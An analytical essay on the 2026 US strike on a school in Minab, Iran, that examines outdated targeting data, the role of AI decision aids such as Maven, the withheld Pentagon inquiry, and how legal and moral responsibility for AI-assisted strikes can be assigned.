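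The firmest count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. It spent months identifying victims and named 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. The two counts match exactly, so they may share sources.

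The evidence of American responsibility is strong. A preliminary US military assessment found the United States at fault, and the UN mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school. President Trump has repeatedly expressed doubt, saying in June, "I don't think it was us."

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. In March the New York Times reported that officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had created the strike's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Investigators did not yet know why the officers had used old data or who had failed to verify it, according to the Oman Observer's reprint of the story, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry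 Says*.

An analyst flagged the change in 2019 with a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account and said the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

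The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the mid-2010s, some of the data the US military used for targets in Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about these flaws, a spokesperson said only that its analysts do thorough work.

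Other safeguards could have caught the mistake. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites, and a small office called the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been updating them. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the lists were out of date. The office stopped updating them after Hegseth cut its staff.

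In target vetting, intelligence staff check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. Vetting is optional under current US doctrine, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included formal vetting.

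The most serious allegation came in a CNN report in July. Three sources said senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Common Dreams' account of the report. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that analysts had been unable to update everything in time.

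The explanation that outdated data caused the strike deserves more confidence than the claim about expediency. Several news organisations have reported it, citing officials or people briefed on the inquiry, and the satellite images support it. The claim about expediency comes from two people whom outsiders cannot identify or question.

### The unpublished investigation

After a strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Staff completed both for Minab within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. But a US official told CNN that the formal investigation begun in March was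 meant to replace the third stage.

Cohen also reports that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from the people involved in the strike. Investigators often need to protect witnesses' statements, but a warning about old records could have left out names and testimony. Commanders still approving strikes in Iran most needed to learn from the error, but if the restriction was as tight as the sources describe, they may have known very little about it.

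The investigating officer submitted a report to Central Command in April. On 19 May Admiral Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The official who spoke to CNN attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By contrast, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

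*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that Congress was pressing for publication. The demand is bipartisan. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that he expected a full report. In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers were withholding the report until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon had not published it by 23 October, and there is no sign that it had by early December.

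### How much AI had to do with it

Officials briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a human error common in wartime, not a fault in new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They told him that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command had built over decades. At the time, the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Crootof (2026) takes a related position in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, and compares Minab with the Kabul strike and with the 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people.

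Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can compare far more images and public records than people can. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Reviewers could also have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, although it is unclear whether anyone did. But better detection would not have been enough, because an analyst using a digital tool had already detected the change in 2019 and the information did not reach the people who needed it.

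Critics accept that the data were old but do not think this clears the software. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an account in which an outdated entry passed through a system like Maven without enough human review. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say the systems largely worked as programmed but people might be unable to keep up.

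Some of this evidence concerns the whole campaign and some concerns the school.

| | The campaign | The school |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's part | Officials confirm that US forces used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons | The Pentagon has published no finding on whether Maven proposed this target, ranked it or only displayed it |
| Old data | Anonymous sources describe warnings that intelligence about Iranian targets was badly out of date | The preliminary inquiry blamed outdated data |
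| Human review | Central Command reviewed targets before the war | The Pentagon has not said who checked this one, or against what |
| Time available | US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours | The Pentagon has not said how long anyone spent on it |

The critics' argument about pace is plausible. Before Maven, US forces could reportedly process only a tenth as many targets a day. At that pace, planners might have reached the base in Minab days later, after someone had rechecked the record. But a naval base so close to the Strait of Hormuz could easily have been among the first 100 targets, and then a slower campaign would have hit it on the same day. The allegation about expediency also only partly supports the critics. It suggests that commanders were in a hurry, but they could have rushed without AI because they wanted to hit many sites before Iran could react.

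Maven's accuracy at recognising objects was probably irrelevant to the error. According to Pentagon data from 2024, quoted by the Air Force Times, it fell below 30% in bad weather and other poor conditions. The sky over Minab was clear, however, and the planners were wrong about what people used the building for. Software that correctly recognised a two-storey building would still have passed on the database's label.

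On present evidence, the failure began with people and an old database, and AI may have made it more likely to end in a strike. Nobody outside the investigation can say how much more likely. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, holds the command responsible either way. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of intelligence.

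### Which risk commanders took

Auditors had reported six years earlier that many records were out of date, and Pentagon staff talked about the problem. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders saw explicit warnings shortly before the attack. But very few people knew that this particular building was a school. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note knew, and perhaps some colleagues did, but apparently none of the people who developed the target did.

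Commanders who read a warning and carry on to save time knowingly take a risk, but that does not mean anyone properly accepted it. Nothing published so far shows that an officer rated the risk, estimated how many of the old entries might now be homes or schools, or asked which headquarters was entitled to accept it. Without even a rough estimate, a commander has no basis for judging that the expected gain is worth the possible loss, which the Army's idea of prudent risk requires. A written assessment may exist among the unpublished papers, but it would not have settled the legal question, because no commander, whatever their rank, may waive feasible checks that protect civilians.

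Commanders have good reason to check less when the enemy is shelling their troops and the guns may move. A naval base does not move, but its ships and officers can leave once a war begins, which was a military reason to strike many sites at once. Still, the United States and Israel started this war, and Central Command's target list had existed for years, so the staff could have done much of the checking beforehand. They could also have struck the rechecked targets first and held back the rest.

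The school was not a difficult site, and checking it would not have taken long. Images from December 2025 showed dozens of people in its courtyard, apparently playing, and it had its own website. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target's record with a recent image and search for the place online, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, which 14 analysts could cover in one 12-hour shift. The ten minutes is a guess, and difficult sites would need far longer.

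Even a small sample might have exposed the wider problem. If 50 of the 1,000 records (an invented figure) described buildings whose use had changed, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but only a 6% chance of including the school. A commander could use a sample to discover that the database was unsafe, but would then have to recheck every record or stop using the old ones. If the reports are accurate, the warnings had already given commanders as much information as a sample could.

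### Proposed changes

Some targeting experts want to connect the separate databases and add more automation. One proposal in the Los Angeles Times investigation is to automatically check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. This check would be cheap and would probably have caught this error. An enemy could abuse it by adding a false school to a public map, so a mismatch should prompt a review rather than automatically remove the target from the list.

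After that investigation appeared, the Pentagon announced a programme for AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step in this direction. An internal memo described by heise online would also give Maven long-term funding across the armed forces. Neither measure by itself corrects the old entries in the database, and if analysts do not correct them, a faster system will deliver them to commanders sooner.

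The House bill has a similar gap. It would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, but at Minab the outdated database might have counted as that source. The bill would be stronger if it also required the second source to be recent.

Staffing is a further constraint. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill targeting posts. A force with this shortage can't easily suspend its software, because too few people can do the work by hand. Restoring the staff who maintained the no-strike lists would help more directly, but there is no sign that Hegseth plans to do so.

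The simplest change would be to make the warnings harder to bypass. Planning software could block a fixed target from a strike list if nobody had rechecked its record recently, for example within the past year. In an emergency, a senior officer could override the block, but only by entering their name and a reason. Vetting old records would no longer be optional, and investigators could find out who had decided to go ahead without relying on anonymous sources.

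## Keeping responsibility with the people who decide

A name on an override shows who made the decision, but investigators still have to work out whether that person did anything wrong. If the brigade commander approves the strike on the two-storey house, but the software's label is wrong and 12 people die in their home, she may have to answer for their deaths in several ways.

### Four kinds of responsibility

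| Kind | Who judges | What they ask about the strike | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | The commander herself, the victims' families, anyone else | What did she know, what could she have found out, and was she free to refuse? | Blame, an apology, a duty to explain |
| Disciplinary | Her own armed force | Did she break an order or neglect a duty? | A reprimand, loss of command |
| Criminal | A court | Did she commit a forbidden act with the state of mind that the crime requires? | Prison |
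| State | Other states, international courts | Did the state's forces break international law? | Compensation, a public acknowledgement |

In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn that using AI in value judgements could cause legal and moral responsibility to diverge. The two often diverged before AI. The US military disciplined 16 people for the 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but prosecuted none of them. It disciplined nobody for the 2021 Kabul drone strike or for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, although the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the flight's Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

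As that payment suggests, a state can compensate victims without finding an officer guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for everything its armed forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The ICRC says that individuals and warring parties also remain responsible for the effects of their attacks, whatever computer program they used. But if the commander took every feasible precaution, the strike may not have broken the law, and the victims' families may have to rely on a voluntary payment.

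### Command responsibility

Senior officers also answer for what their subordinates do. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to prevent breaches of the law by the people under their control, suppress and report any that occur, and make sure their troops know the rules. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a military commander criminally liable for a crime by forces under her effective control if it resulted from her failure to control them properly, she knew or should have known about it, and she did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

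The last condition can be hard to prove. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country.

Article 28 applies to crimes that people commit, and a program cannot commit one. If the commander's staff honestly believed the software's label, they probably committed no crime either, so their superiors have none to answer for. The commander could be liable if an officer had been approving targets that he knew were homes and the commander had ignored complaints about him.

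Oddly, the "should have known" standard lets the ICC convict a commander who carelessly failed to notice her subordinates' crimes, but the court usually cannot convict her for carelessly bombing the wrong house herself.

### Whether knowingly running a risk is a crime

The ICC could convict the commander of attacking civilians only if it found that she meant to attack them. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires, and an honest belief that the house was a command post would do so. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. The separate crime of causing excessive incidental harm requires her to have known that the harm would be clearly excessive, but she expected to endanger two people, not 12. She may therefore not be guilty of any crime.

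She knew the label might be wrong. But under the ICC's general rule, a person intends a result only if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have interpreted the second condition as requiring near-certainty, and a 15% chance falls far short of that. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard in the Galić case, where it accepted recklessness but not negligence.

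Recklessness means consciously running a risk without a good enough reason. Knowing about the risk isn't enough, since every commander knows that some strikes go wrong. If a commander waited an hour, saw couriers at the house and then approved the strike, she knowingly ran a risk of under 1% that it was a home, and hardly anyone would call that reckless. If a drone was already overhead and she refused to look at its footage because she wanted to move on to the next target, a court that accepts recklessness might well convict her. The United States has not joined the ICC, but its military courts can also punish negligence, for example as dereliction of duty.

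Marta Bo, a legal researcher, applies these rules to Minab in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers the failures at Minab so obvious that it would be hard to deny that those responsible at least consciously accepted the risk of attacking civilians.

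That conclusion, published in March, went beyond the evidence available at the time. The people who developed the target reportedly did not know that it was a school, and they could not have consciously accepted a risk they had not noticed. Her argument better fits the later allegation about senior commanders. If they bypassed warnings about old records, they knew of some risk, although a general warning about a database is weaker evidence than a warning about a specific building.

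### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machine learning creates a deeper problem than careless or hurried officers. Normally, the operator of a machine is responsible for what it does because she can predict and control it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can do this, even in principle, with a machine that learns, so it would be wrong to hold either its manufacturer or its operator responsible. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

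Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who could be tried for it. The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and neither they nor the commanding officer can control the choices it makes after learning from experience. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death, because combatants owe their enemies at least that much respect. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

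Most of this discussion concerns weapons that select their own targets. Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids the problem of who is responsible in the short to medium term, but he finds a version of the problem in decision aids too. A fighter pilot may have to rely on icons that an AI system has marked as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if an icon is wrong.

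In many cases we can hold the commander responsible. Sparrow compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts that some shells will land off target. A recommendation that a person may reject seems closer to artillery than to the autonomous aircraft he imagines. The commander cannot predict which labels will be wrong, but she can learn how often errors occur, ask for a second source or leave the software switched off. Himmelreich also explains a commander's responsibility by her control, in cases where she has a real choice about whether to use a weapon. Wood and Rebera note that using an opaque system may be negligent if its users can foresee that its unpredictability will be dangerous.

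In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) similarly argue that someone who gives a learner driver the keys and then fails to supervise him is responsible if the learner crashes. Adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings, even though the children make some decisions of their own. An army that relies on software with known weaknesses is responsible in much the same way, though its motives are usually better.

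### Failures for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller nevertheless think that some deaths may be nobody's fault. They start with a bridge that ought to carry 5-ton vehicles for 100 years, and call this required degree of reliability its "tolerance level". If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses because someone drives a 7-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. But nobody is to blame if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years and making it stronger would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

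In their scheme, public authorities regulate how reliable a military robot must be, engineers build it to that standard, and commanders use it within its stated limits. Anyone who fails at their part is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part and the machine still kills a civilian, nobody may be to blame, although someone may owe compensation.

Suppose a commander has set a ceiling of 1 error in 500 for a targeting aid. If the aid makes 20 errors in 10,000 recommendations, it is working as required, but if it makes 60, somebody has failed. A single wrong strike cannot show whether the aid is over the ceiling. Simpson and Müller compare this to a malaria drug that may cause hallucinations in up to 1 patient in 1,000, where one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that rate. An army that does not count its errors therefore cannot use their scheme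 to assign blame.

They also require that the robots put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible. This rules out software that is wrong less often than the staff it replaces but speeds up strikes so much that it puts more civilians at risk.

The scheme is a good way to judge the people who build and approve a system. It is less useful for judging the commander, because the law requires her to take feasible precautions in every attack. Even if the software's error rate is tolerable, she has no excuse for ignoring the drone footage of this house.

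To close the responsibility gap, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that a force may use autonomous weapons only if someone accepts responsibility in advance for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit", and *A Moral Bind?* (2023) summarises the proposal. The person must accept the responsibility voluntarily and with full knowledge of the risks, so it cannot come automatically with a rank. Taddeo and Blanchard do not allow the gambit for lethal weapons, because that would mean gambling with other people's lives.

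Their reason for that exception also applies to the house. The commander's willingness to take the blame doesn't make the 12 residents safer or allow her to skip a check. It is more useful after the strike, because an officer who accepts blame as openly as Ramos did spares the families a long search for someone to answer their questions. But she must accept the blame voluntarily, and that condition is difficult to meet in an army. If her superiors have ordered the brigade to use the software, her signature may only show that she obeyed the order.

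### Moral crumple zones

Taking responsibility in advance could also make it easier to blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents with automated systems and the press coverage that followed. She found that responsibility may fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology.

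An *Observer* column, *Moral crumple zones*, cites the safety driver in a self-driving Uber car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation tends to cause.

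The driver was at fault, but so were the people who gave her a tedious job that humans do badly. An officer who has 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets could be in a worse position, because she might pay full attention and still miss an error. Blaming her alone would be unfair, and the next officer would still have only 86 seconds per target.

To judge an officer fairly, investigators would ask whether a competent officer could have caught the error with the same time, information and authority. This could be tested by planting false recommendations and counting how many reviewers catch when working at the same pace. If they catch nine out of ten, an officer who misses an obvious mistake should have to explain why. If they catch only one in ten, the people who set the pace should be held responsible for the strike.

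Lack of time excuses an officer only if she did not cause the shortage. A commander who chose to approve 300 hard cases in one day, when her staff could properly check 120, cannot use lack of time as an excuse. A commander has a much better defence if she asked for more reviewers, did not get them, and reported that the checks had become a formality.

### Many contributors

If the people who set the pace are partly responsible, those who wrote the software, bought it and maintained its data may be too. In *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, Vuletić (2026) argues that responsibility then becomes diffuse. A commander remains formally accountable, but software and several human approvals have already determined what she sees, and no single person may have fully controlled how the decision developed. The article is conceptual and contains no data on how often this happens. Diffuse responsibility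 is plausible in the Minab case, where officials attributed the inquiry's delay partly to failures at several levels.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that too many people are responsible. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener thinks the same is true of everyone who contributes to a harm through an AI system and has a duty to guard against it. He also thinks that adding a tenth contributor does not reduce what the other nine must answer for, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them.

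He admits that this creates a dilemma, because questioning everyone is impractical and picking out a few people is arbitrary and unjust. Questioning everyone is easier in an army than elsewhere, because an army has investigators and can order its members to cooperate. It could ask everyone involved to explain their part, then blame only those the inquiry finds at fault.

Assigning duties by role beforehand makes the choice less arbitrary. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) distinguishes developers and users from integrators, who connect a system to an organisation's existing databases and procedures. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but the roles in targeting are similar. When something goes wrong, people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" and forget the integrators. Yet an analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the targeting database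 because nobody had linked the system containing the note to that database. Bo adds that platforms like Maven can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that if planners had fed such a system outdated records and failed to set it up properly, that alone would have breached the duty to take feasible precautions.

After a mistaken strike on the house, an inquiry might find any of the following, and several could be true at once.

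| Finding | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The supplier knew that the model often mistook homes for command posts and kept quiet | Developers |
| Officials bought the system without asking for test results | Buyers |
| The display left out the date when an analyst last checked the building | Integrators |
| A general lowered the threshold because targets were running short | The general |
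| Reviewers had 86 seconds per target and no second source | Whoever set the pace and the staffing |
| Drone footage showed washing in the yard, but the commander did not look | The commander |

How much blame each person deserves depends on what they knew and how carefully they acted. Santoro, in his essay for the Modern War Institute, points out that armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would judge designers and buyers the same way. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith deserves less blame than one who ignored a known fault, as does a procurement officer who evaluated the system rigorously compared with one who barely looked at it.

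Santoro thinks the legal frameworks for this exist and only need extending. Extending them to civilians is a bigger step than he suggests. Courts-martial do not normally try a company's engineers, and foreign victims have little chance of suing the company. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected claims over Flight 655 against both the government and the companies that had worked on Aegis. A buyer can partly make up for this with a contract that requires the supplier to disclose known faults, keep old versions of the software and send its engineers to answer investigators' questions.

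### Records, logs and reviews

Keeping responsibility with the people who decide depends on establishing later who knew what. A force should first name the person who accepted each risk: one for putting the system into service, one for the error limit in the operation, and one for the strike. Then nobody can claim that they thought someone else had accepted it. An urgent attack can be delayed if one of these people is asleep or travelling, so each needs a deputy. Each must also have the power to refuse, or the force has only chosen in advance who will be blamed for a risk they could not prevent.

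The staff should also add the commander's reasons for using the system to their written record of its known limits. Such a record helps an honest commander, but a careless one has more to fear from it and may prefer vague wording or avoid asking questions whose answers would go on file. Recording reasons for individual strikes also takes time. If 20 reviewers have 240 hours between them each day, spending a minute on each of 1,000 approvals would take about 17 of those hours. Requiring reasons only for the 100 buildings in towns would take less than two hours.

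The software can record the rest automatically: the recommendation, the score, the version, the age of the data, and what the officer opened before deciding. For language models, the log must include the exact output, because the model might give investigators a different answer if they ran it again, or the supplier might have withdrawn it. Bo suggests that audit trails based on blockchain, which makes records hard to alter secretly, could help investigators. Keeping a copy of the log outside the chain of command would probably work nearly as well.

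Logs can show what was on the screen but not what the officer thought about it. Officers who know that the software is timing them may leave a file open for a minute without reading it. An enemy who stole the logs would learn which disguises fool the system, so the force has to guard them closely, and this secrecy also keeps the logs from victims' families.

People who object to a strike need protection, because their warnings make it harder for a commander to claim later not to have known of a problem. If an analyst notes that a target's record is nine years old and the commander strikes anyway, what would have been an honest mistake may become evidence of recklessness. That gives a superior a reason to discourage such notes. A force could forbid reprisals, require the software to attach each objection to the target's record, and send a copy to a headquarters above the officer concerned.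 American law already protects service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, but those routes are too slow for a strike planned for the same day. Some objections will be mistaken, and some people will object to everything to protect themselves, so senior staff will have to spend time sorting through the objections.

After a harmful strike, two separate reviews may work better than one. People are more likely to admit mistakes if nobody can use their words to punish them, but victims and courts also need to know who was at fault. After aircraft accidents, the US Air Force holds a safety investigation, in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate investigation whose report it can publish. A force could do the same for mistaken strikes. Safety investigators would quickly warn other headquarters about the problem without naming witnesses, while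 accountability investigators would gather their own evidence and publish their findings by a fixed date. This takes more investigators, and some candid testimony would never reach a court. A state can pay the victims' families without first finding anyone guilty, so neither review needs to delay that help.
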